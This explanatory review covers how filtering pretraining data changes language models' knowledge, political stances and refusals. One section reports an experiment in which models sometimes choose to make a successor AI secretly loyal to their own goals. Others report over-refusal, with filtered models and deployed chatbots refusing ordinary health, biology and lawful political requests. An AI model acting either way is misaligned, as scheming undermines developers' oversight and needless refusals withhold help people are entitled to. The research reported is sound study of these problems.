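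A chess experiment by Marosi and Antal suggests that a model may learn only what new examples directly show. They took a model trained on games without any checks and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block with another piece. The model became much better at answering knight checks but slightly worse at positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

Models recover more of the lost knowledge when they are trained on broader material. Marosi and Antal also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text with 97% of the material on the programming language Rust filtered out. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. With further training on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of this gap using 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. *The Effectiveness and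 Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for protein models. Fine-tuning that included viral proteins closed part of the gap left by filtering, and further training on the withheld data closed it completely.

A developer can thus restore missing knowledge with fairly little further training on the text that the filter removed. After a privacy filter, though, the developer is trying to avoid training on that text.

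### Models that can look things up

Many chatbots can search the web or read documents that a user provides, so it also matters whether a filtered model can use information it did not learn in training. Rathi and Radford cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that document filtering does not stop a model from using relevant documents that someone puts in the prompt. This is a weakness for a developer worried about weapons, but it helps the nurse's colleague who wants to know how a union vote works.

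*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a personal-data filter. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text, but in one model's copy they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The software used to replace the names missed 10–13% of them, but the models trained on the altered text still lost almost all ability to answer factual questions from memory.

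The masked models answered questions from documents better than normal models did. When given passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a masked model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 44.9% of the questions in one test, compared with 35.7% for the normal model. The masked model also declined to answer more often when the evidence was insufficient.

The experiment shows that a model can lose its memory for names and still read well, but this does not mean that privacy filters improve models. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned every model for each test and replaced the names in the questions and documents too, so the masked model could answer only by reading the document. They also masked far more than a privacy filter would, including names that are not secret, such as those of unions. A model that never sees a union's name cannot learn what that union has achieved.

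Search helps only if a useful document exists and the tool finds it. If the nurse's post is still online, the tool could retrieve her practical advice along with her name and diagnosis.

### Whether filtering helps when compute is plentiful

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) challenges the belief that bad text makes models worse, which is the main reason developers filter web text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto trained models of different sizes on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on each of five filtered versions of it, going through the same text many times. The gentlest filter, which required a few common English words, kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest kept 2.1%.

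The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when models were trained with little computation, but it beat all five filtered versions when there was enough computation and the model had at least 330 million parameters. Large enough models even benefited from additional web pages whose words Mohri and colleagues had randomly shuffled. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to appear together, and a large enough model can apparently learn from it without getting worse at ordinary text.

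For the whole of Common Crawl, they project that training on unfiltered data would become the best choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26, or 2,000 times fewer, so quality filters still make sense for now.

Mohri and colleagues tested filters for language and quality, and measured how well models predict general text. A topic filter is different because much of what it removes is good text. Their result gives no reason to think that more computation makes up for a missing subject. In the medical experiments, the gap grew with computation. Together, the two lines of work suggest that models lose more knowledge to filtering as they improve, because a larger model could have learned more from the missing text.

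Web text on these subjects also seems reliable enough for models to benefit from it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model check them against the correct answers. For world religions, they found an average of 5.89 supporting documents per question and none that contradicted the answer. For medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. This was a brief keyword-based check, and it might have missed sources such as misleading patient forums.

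### From a medical filter to a privacy filter

The 7,000-fold slowdown does not apply to privacy filters. The medical filters were designed to remove textbooks, encyclopedia entries and journal articles, which contain the answers to exam questions. A personal-data filter that works as intended keeps these texts, because they rarely describe identifiable patients. Even an imprecise filter like the one in the earlier worked example, which keeps 44% of the medical text that exposes nobody, would leave plenty for a model to learn from.

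Privacy filters also miss more of what they are meant to remove. Glarou and Jaggi set their threshold low enough to catch nearly every medical document, which also produced many false alarms. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels and found that, when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A personal-data filter that overlooks many protected facts also leaves the surrounding text in the corpus, which harms the nurse's privacy but helps the model learn about her illness.

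Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of excluding whole websites for copyright reasons. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same collection without the sites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away, which left 8% fewer tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models averaged 42.5% and 42.8% respectively, which is practically the same. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

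They attribute this mainly to other sites republishing news articles or reporting the same facts, so blocking the original publisher removes little information. Specialised medical knowledge was more easily lost. In a separate test, the researchers continued training a model with and without medical sites that had opted out, and the version without them performed noticeably worse on this knowledge.

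Most forum posts appear nowhere else, so excluding a patients' forum may completely remove a description of a relapse nine hours into a night shift, even though the definition of a relapse remains on hundreds of other pages. None of these experiments could detect that loss, because their questions came from exams, encyclopedias, research articles and common searches. The main experiment's definition of medicine also excluded mental illness and pregnancy, which people often write about from personal experience. The medical results therefore probably overstate how much textbook knowledge a privacy filter removes, and they provide almost no evidence about the loss of first-hand knowledge.

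### Which facts would go first

Research on rare facts gives some idea of what a privacy filter would remove from a model's knowledge. This section's predictions are inferences, because nobody has trained models with and without such a filter and compared their answers about rare illnesses, small denominations or local unions.

Models learn a fact less reliably when fewer documents mention it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that each mention of a fact slightly adjusts the model's parameters. A rare fact gets far fewer of these adjustments than a common one, and later training on other text can overwrite them. The model can also often reduce its loss more by guessing something common than by learning the exact answer.

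The chess formula shows why filtering would make this worse. If a filter keeps 44% of the documents that state a fact, and the model learns nothing about it from other text, the odds of a right answer fall to 44% of what they were. The probability of a right answer might fall from 99% to 98% for a well-known fact, but from 50% to 31% for a half-learned one. It would fall from 5% to about 2% for a fact that the unfiltered model would rarely have got right anyway. The biggest losses are therefore among half-learned facts. As models grow, more rare facts fall into this group.

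A fact can also disappear altogether. If each document has a 44% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a fact has a 56% chance of being lost if it appears in one document, 31% if it appears in two and 6% if it appears in five. But documents about an obscure subject are often in the same place. If all five are posts on one members' forum, excluding the forum removes them all.

The medical literature would still supply the symptoms and standard treatment of a rare illness, but knowledge of what it is like to live with the illness and which everyday adjustments help would be more at risk. An encyclopedia may record when a small denomination was founded and what it teaches, but perhaps only its members describe how it treats someone who wants to leave. The only record of a union dispute at one hospital may be a few posts and a local newspaper article. If the article names the union's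 representative, a personal-data filter could remove the article too.

Recent evidence suggests that models are already weak on such subjects. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even though the prompt described the patient's symptoms and other findings. They also report that models often invent answers about local statutes and lower courts' procedural rules, which are similar to the details that matter in a local labour dispute. Filtering would further reduce the number of relevant documents, though it has not been shown to cause any of these failures.

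Supplying a document helps here as well. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds a relevant document in a model's pretraining data and shows it to the model along with the question. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with only a few related documents in the data. If a filter has removed those documents, the system has no relevant document to retrieve.

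The person asking may not notice that anything is missing. *RPDR* (2026), which describes a method for answering questions about rare facts, notes that models tend to confuse these facts with more popular ones. Someone who asks how a small nurses' union handles disputes over night shifts could get a confident description of how a much larger union does it.

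## What filtering does to a model's stances

No published study seems to have removed political, religious or union text from training data under a privacy rule and then measured the resulting model's stances. *DataComp-LM* (2024) released a huge pool of web text for training experiments. Its documentation states that the pool very probably contains people's political opinions and religious beliefs, and it encourages research on filtering them out. Stranisci and colleagues predict that a model trained without certain political viewpoints could not represent them and would therefore lean politically, but they did not train one.

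A filter can change a model's stances only if it shifts the balance of views in the training text and the model picks up that shift. The closest evidence concerns political text in general and, in one experiment, text about AI. None of it comes from a personal-data filter.

### The balance of political text

The broadest study of political text in training data is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues first posted in 2025 and have since revised. They chose three models whose training data is public and hardly overlaps: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training sets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics.

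Two mid-sized language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered both centrist and non-political texts. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the document got the left or right label. If they chose opposite sides, the same model's label was always used. The prompt described left and right in American terms, with "estate tax" as a left-leaning phrase and "death tax" as a right-leaning one.

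| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last tenth of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT set | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
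| DPO set | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the four pretraining sets leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the two post-training sets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six sets, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29.

The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier misses more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by counting pages from news outlets with a known leaning. In the three pretraining sets that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the matched pages came from left-leaning outlets. This check is weaker than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) lean left.

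### From documents to stances

A label of left or right is too coarse to compare with a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. They had a language model judge whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and calculated the stance of a whole training set as

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

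RefinedWeb, for example, had 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, a score of +0.59. On restricting migration, it had 234 in favour and 280 against, a score of −0.09.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help voters in seven European countries find the party closest to their views. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. Because models often react to wording, a single answer is weak evidence of a stance. The researchers therefore wrote each statement in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

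A model's stance on an issue is its average score on the relevant statements, from −1 to +1. A score near either end means the model takes the same side however the question is worded, and a score near zero means it doesn't consistently take one side. A model that agrees with everything scores closer to zero because the statements include negated and inverted versions.

The researchers then compared each model's eight stances with those of its training text. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of model and text. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the stages of OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

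### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Eight issues are very few for a correlation. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. Five of the seven pairings also come from one model family. Ceron and colleagues point out that the result is an association and doesn't show that changing the text would change the model.

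The way the issues are set up is also a problem, because support counts as left-wing on four of the eight and right-wing on the other four. A text and a model that both lean left will score high on the same four issues and low on the rest, which produces a high correlation even if nothing else about them matches. Based on the published counts for RefinedWeb, an imaginary model that took the left-wing side of all eight issues with equal strength would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2 does.

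So the figure of 0.88 mostly reflects the text and the models leaning the same way. On law and order, they were also similar in how strongly they leaned. It was the issue with the weakest stance in most of the training sets, and most of the models hardly took a side on it either.

Comparing the training sets with each other is more informative about the effect of filters than comparing them with models. The developers of the four pretraining sets chose and cleaned their text in different ways, yet the text in all four leaned the same way on all eight issues, and the sets' stances correlated at 0.96 on average. If ordinary filtering had a large effect on the political balance of web text, the sets would probably differ more. This suggests that not every filter will noticeably change a model's stances.

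The correlation is not strong evidence against an effect, because it ignores overall strength. If a filter halved the strength of a training set's stance on every issue, the correlation between the filtered and unfiltered versions would still be exactly 1. On free-market economic policy, the strength of the stance in The Pile and RefinedWeb differed from that in the two OLMo 3 sets by a factor of roughly two, and strength also differed clearly on foreign policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation keeps the direction of a stance but can change its strength. None of this curation was intended to remove people's political opinions, and a filter with that purpose would remove much more of the relevant text.

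### A politics filter that misses more on one side

In a test on 2,923 human-labelled news articles, this study's classifier had a recall of 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones. It usually erred by labelling a left-leaning article neutral, so a developer who used a similar classifier to remove all political text would probably leave some left-leaning articles in.

Suppose also that the shares measured in Dolma 3 are exactly right, with 3.84% of documents leaning left and 2.17% leaning right. (They come from the same imperfect classifier, so this is an assumption for the sake of the example.) The ratio after filtering is

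ratio after = ratio before × (1 − recall for left) / (1 − recall for right)

which gives 1.77 × 0.41 / 0.25, or about 2.9. The table also shows the result with the recall that Ceron and colleagues measured on a small set of general web documents, 0.81 for left and 0.89 for right. Its percentages are shares of the original collection.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
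| After, with recall as on news | 1.57% | 0.54% | 2.9 |
| After, with recall as on web text | 0.73% | 0.24% | 3.1 |

The developer wanted less political text in the data, and with the news figures, the filter removes about two thirds of it. But the left-leaning share of what remains rises from 64% to 74% because, as in the earlier union example, a document's chance of being removed depends on its stance.

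A more thorough filter doesn't necessarily help. If a filter caught 98% of left-leaning documents and 99% of right-leaning ones, the political documents it missed would make up only about 0.1% of the original documents. But the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would double to about 3.5, because the filter would miss left-leaning documents at twice the rate.

The direction of the shift depends entirely on the classifier. If the two news figures were swapped, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and the filter would have balanced the data by accident. The gap on news articles is too large to be due to chance, but the gap on web documents could be, because it comes from only 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning texts.

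It is also unclear whether a model's stances depend on the ratio or on the surplus of left-leaning documents, which falls from 1.7% to 1.0% of the original collection in the news example. If a model answers a question about taxes mainly from text about taxes, as it presumably does, the ratio is the better guide. But with so much less text to learn from, the model might also take any side less consistently.

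A filter on a different subject can also shift the political balance. Ceron and colleagues grouped samples of the left-leaning and right-leaning documents by topic. In three of the four pretraining sets, a topic about Jesus, the church and the Bible was among the 20 most common in right-leaning documents but not in left-leaning ones. In both OLMo 3 pretraining sets, the reverse was true of a topic that included gay rights, race and women. If texts about Christianity made up 20% of the right-leaning documents and 5% of the left-leaning ones, a topic filter that removed them all would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 from 1.77 to 2.10. A word list that removes text about sexual orientation, as C4's did, could lower the ratio.

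The study provides very little evidence about unions. None of its eight issues is about organised labour, and a topic on workers, discrimination and employment law was common on both sides.

### Models trained on slanted text

Experiments that change only the training text can show whether a model picks up a shift in that text's balance. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Each collection contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news media or the discussion site Reddit. They then gave the models the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

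The models' stances generally shifted toward those of the text they were trained on. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other changes were small. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes, which suggests that what it had learned in its original pretraining was hard to override.

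Feng and colleagues had already removed hateful text from all six collections, so a toxicity filter evidently doesn't remove a political slant. They warn that trying to filter out the slant itself risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

Training on Reddit posts also moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news articles. If this is true more generally, a filter that removes what people write about themselves but keeps journalism would remove the text that more strongly influences a model's social views. This is weak evidence, because the comparison uses only a handful of training runs with one small model.

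Feng and colleagues then trained the slanted models to detect misinformation. The left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, while the right-leaning models did the opposite. Developers build many classifiers on top of language models, so this is one way a filter could miss more text from one political side.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages. Each copy then went through the same ordinary post-training in English.

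The researchers asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered that it is, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

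This is good evidence that the content of political text can change a model's stance, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. But they added text instead of removing it, and Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese. Removing some of the English text on a much-discussed issue would probably have far less effect than adding thousands of articles in a language that was scarce in the model's training data. By the same reasoning, a filter could have a larger effect on a model's stance toward a small denomination, or toward unions in a country whose language has few speakers, because a few thousand documents may be most of what exists about them.

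Waight and colleagues also studied government control of the media, which is closer to data removal because censored criticism never reaches a web crawl. They compared commercial models' answers about the governments of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, the answers were more favourable in the country's language than in English. But governments that control the media also publish a lot, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the missing criticism.

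### Removing a subject and measuring a disposition

The experiment closest in design to a topic filter is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DataComp-LM project, and changed only the text about AI.

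For one model, Tice and colleagues used a word list to remove text about AI. Some terms, such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", were enough on their own to exclude a document. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" and "dangerous" in the same text. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The researchers accepted more false alarms so that they would miss as little as possible. They replaced the removed documents with more of the remaining text, so the filtered model did not train on less data.

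Another model was trained on unfiltered data plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems face a difficult choice and act well. A further model was trained on filtered data with the same documents added.

Each test scenario had two options. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the system's own. The table shows how often the models chose the option that goes against what the developers intend, which researchers call misaligned. The last column shows results for post-trained models that were told they were an AI assistant.

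| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, positive text added | 9% | 12% |
| Filtered, positive text added | 4% | 11% |

The filter clearly changed the model's disposition, so removing text on a subject can affect more than what a model knows. The change was in the expected direction, because the word list was designed to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI.

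Adding a small amount of positive text had a much larger effect than removing 9% of the data. Once the positive text was added, filtering made little further difference, and almost none after post-training. The added documents covered the same scenarios as many of the test questions, which would make them look more effective than they are. On questions that no documents had been written for, adding the documents still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while filtering alone reduced them to 22%.

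For a filter on union text, this suggests looking at what remains as well as what is removed. If union websites with good arguments for unions survive, losing many members' posts may hardly affect a model's stance, even though the first-hand detail is missing. If little of the remaining text supports unions, the same loss could affect the model's stance a great deal. This is an inference from a very different subject. The test on AI measured how a model behaves when it plays the character the documents describe, whereas people write about unions as members, opponents or observers.

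Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because training runs are expensive, and choosing between two written options is a crude measure of how a model would act. But the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is much larger than the variation across prompt wordings.

### Whether post-training overrides the filter

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which developers could in principle use to correct a filter's effects. In post-training, OLMo 3's base model learns first from example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Ceron and colleagues could trace this process because OLMo 3's developers have published the data and intermediate versions for most stages.

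The model's stance stayed on the same side of each issue at every stage, and only its strength changed. The correlation between the stances in the training text and the model's stances was 0.91 for the last part of pretraining and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The post-training sets contain less political text, but it is more one-sided. The stance in the supervised fine-tuning conversations was significantly stronger than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, including migration, the welfare state and the environment.

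Post-training therefore reinforced an existing leaning. This doesn't show that post-training would fail to override one, because the pretraining and post-training data leaned the same way. Testing that would require post-training data that leans the other way or not at all.

Other work suggests that post-training can largely set a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes them and preference training rarely changes them afterwards. If that holds, a developer who wants to correct a skew should do it in the example conversations used for fine-tuning, because preference training is unlikely to change much.

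In both experiments that changed pretraining text, ordinary post-training did not erase the effect of the change. Llama 2 still favoured the Chinese government after English post-training that had nothing to do with China. In the AI experiment, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by 14 percentage points before post-training. Afterwards they differed by 10 points if the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, 6 if it also called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, and 4 if it gave no such description. Tice and colleagues included safety examples in post-training, but these mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests. Examples aimed at the behaviour they were testing might have removed the remaining difference.

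The effect of a filter probably depends on how much attention developers later pay to the subject. Developers have good reason to train a chatbot to be even-handed about abortion or elections, since users and journalists test it on these subjects all the time. Far fewer people check what it says about a small religious community or about joining a hospital workers' union, so a skew from pretraining would be more likely to survive there.

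Tice and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a model trained on many extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned option more often than the unfiltered model before post-training, but much less often afterwards (27% against 41%). They suggest that a model may be easier to train away from a behaviour it knows well. If the same held for politics, removing one side's arguments could make it harder to teach a model to treat that side fairly. However, this is at best a possibility, because the model ended up worse than the unfiltered one when they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining.

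It is very hard to tell which stage of training a finished chatbot's leaning comes from. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 that separates Republican from Democratic language. Suppressing this pattern made some answers neutral, but others still leaned left on repealing Obamacare and right on public health insurance for all. Tam suggests that a remaining leftward lean could come from the balance of the training text or the preferences of the people who rated answers during post-training, but the experiment could not separate these causes.

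## What filtering does to a model's willingness to discuss a subject

A chatbot may give no useful answer about a subject because it lacks the knowledge, because post-training taught it to decline, or because a guardrail blocked its answer. A pretraining filter directly causes only the first of these, but it can also change how a model responds to later refusal training. The experiments closest to this question filtered toxic language or medical text, not personal data.

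### Three causes of silence

Suppose one person asks a chatbot whether a hospital can fire nurses for going on strike, and another asks how doctors diagnose depression. The table gives invented examples of the responses each might get.

| Cause | Question about strike law | Question about depression |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | A fluent answer that applies another country's rules | A confident list of symptoms that would fit many illnesses |
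| Post-training taught it to decline | A polite refusal to give legal advice, with a suggestion to ask a lawyer | Sympathy and advice to see a doctor, but nothing about how diagnosis works |
| A guardrail blocks the answer | A fixed notice or an error message | An answer that appears on the screen and then vanishes |

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject rarely refuses to discuss it. The filtered models in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, for example, gave confident wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance. A pretraining filter is therefore more likely to cause bad answers than refusals, unless developers train the model to admit ignorance.

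Users can sometimes tell when a guardrail has blocked an answer. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal after it had generated the text. In other cases, a user could easily mistake a guardrail for the model's own caution. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Opus refused far more questions about biology than other models, and attributes this to separate classifiers.

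Counting refusals does not separate these causes. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu et al., 2025) sorts answers into complete refusals, partial refusals that mix help with reservations, direct answers, and irrelevant or nonsensical failures. "I don't know" counts as a complete refusal, as does a refusal on safety grounds. A confident but wrong answer about strike law would count as a direct answer. The paper defines censorship as refusal tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content, and leaves out softer forms such as selective omission. A model could therefore never refuse and still leave out everything that union members have written about strikes.

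### Toxicity filters and later control

Some researchers argue that a model has to learn about undesirable material before developers can teach it to handle that material well. The evidence comes mainly from toxic language.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the web corpus C4. They started from a version without C4's word-list filter, scored each document from 0 to 1 with the toxicity classifier Perspective, and removed those above a chosen threshold. They then measured how much toxic text the models produced and how well the models recognised it after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows average changes relative to the unfiltered model.

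| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Any with a word on C4's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the models worse at recognising toxicity. Their score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest of the four recognition tests, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on another. The smaller amount of training data probably doesn't explain the loss, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%.

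Later papers, including the one by Rathi and Radford, cite this work as evidence that filtering makes models harder to align, or train to behave as their developers intend. A model that is worse at recognising abuse might be harder to teach to avoid it, but Longpre and colleagues measured only recognition and output and did not test this.

Li, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing it in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity on the Toxigen test, which is scored from 0 to 100.

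| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. The model trained on some 4chan posts was more toxic before these treatments but less toxic after every one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has processed enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text from the model's internal activity more accurately when its training data included 4chan posts, though the average improvement was only about one percentage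 point.

Preference training worked much better on the model with 4chan posts in its training data, but supervised fine-tuning worked only slightly better. With steering, the advantage shrank once 4chan posts exceeded 10% of the data. The models with 4chan posts had more training text, and Li and colleagues did not compare them with models given the same amount of additional harmless text. They also measured toxic output, not refusals. A model can discuss racism at length without being abusive, so lower toxicity is not evidence that a model is more or less willing to discuss a subject.

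### Teaching a model to refuse medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested refusals by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained to chat, on two kinds of request. The training examples paired health questions that people commonly search for with a one-sentence refusal, and general requests unrelated to medicine with a normal answer. A model that learned the rule correctly would refuse new health questions and answer everything else. The researchers repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

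The result depended on how they had filtered the pretraining text:

- With token removal, where a placeholder had replaced the medical words, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. It did not refuse noticeably more general requests.
- With loss masking, where the medical words had stayed in the text as context, the model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did.
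- With document filtering, the model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had largely failed to learn the difference.

Of the three filtering methods, therefore, only token removal makes models better at learning to refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. That fits the difference between the two kinds of token filtering. After token removal, a word like "botulism" is almost completely new to the model, which makes it easy to recognize as a word to refuse. After loss masking, the model has still seen the word in context, so the signal is weaker. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the remaining documents, which may also weaken the signal, but the experiment does not establish why that model did so badly.

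Rathi and Radford also tested whether small models could distinguish between subjects within medicine. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The classifiers did substantially worse with token-filtered models than with unfiltered ones, although both kinds of model could separate medical from non-medical text about equally well. The researchers conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

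### Whether the results conflict

The models had to learn different things about toxicity and medicine, which is why the two sets of findings seem to contradict each other. Toxicity is a manner of speech, and a model needs many examples to recognize it because the same slur can appear in a threat, a court ruling or a victim's account. A model can refuse every medical question just by recognizing the vocabulary, since medicine is a body of knowledge with its own terms. Recognizing those terms may be easier if they are unfamiliar.

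Refusing to discuss a subject also takes much less knowledge than discussing it. A receptionist who knows nothing about depression can follow an instruction to refer every question about it to a doctor, but explaining how a doctor distinguishes depression from grief requires knowing something about both. A developer wants a model to be both ignorant of dangerous knowledge and unwilling to answer questions about it, but usually wants the model to discuss health, religion, politics and unions freely without revealing private facts about identifiable people.

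Such a model has to make distinctions within a subject. It should answer a question about the early symptoms of multiple sclerosis but not one about whether a particular nurse has the disease. Both questions contain the same medical terms, so the model couldn't use unfamiliar vocabulary to decide which one to refuse. The results on neurology and on toxicity suggest that a model trained on little text about illness would have more difficulty learning this distinction. This is an inference, because none of these experiments included questions about private individuals or used a personal-data filter, which would remove less medical text.

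The poor result for document filtering matters more in practice, because removing whole documents is a common way to filter. If the result holds for larger models, a developer who filters out documents about a subject and then trains the model to refuse certain questions about it could end up with a chatbot that also refuses unrelated requests. However, the result comes from models of a single size that were trained to refuse every question about health, which developers of ordinary chatbots would rarely want. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about depression, because the researchers' definition of medicine left out mental illness.

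### Refusals in deployed models

The most detailed recent evidence on politics comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused the English-language requests.

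| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two smaller open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed to officially approved channels. It had already explained how to run a petition, so ignorance of petitions was evidently not the reason. It might know less about Chinese law, but the medical experiments suggest that a model with such a gap would usually give a poor answer instead of refusing.

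The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests for help organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The difference was similar for pro-government activity (53.7% against 23.6%). For matched activities with no political content, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

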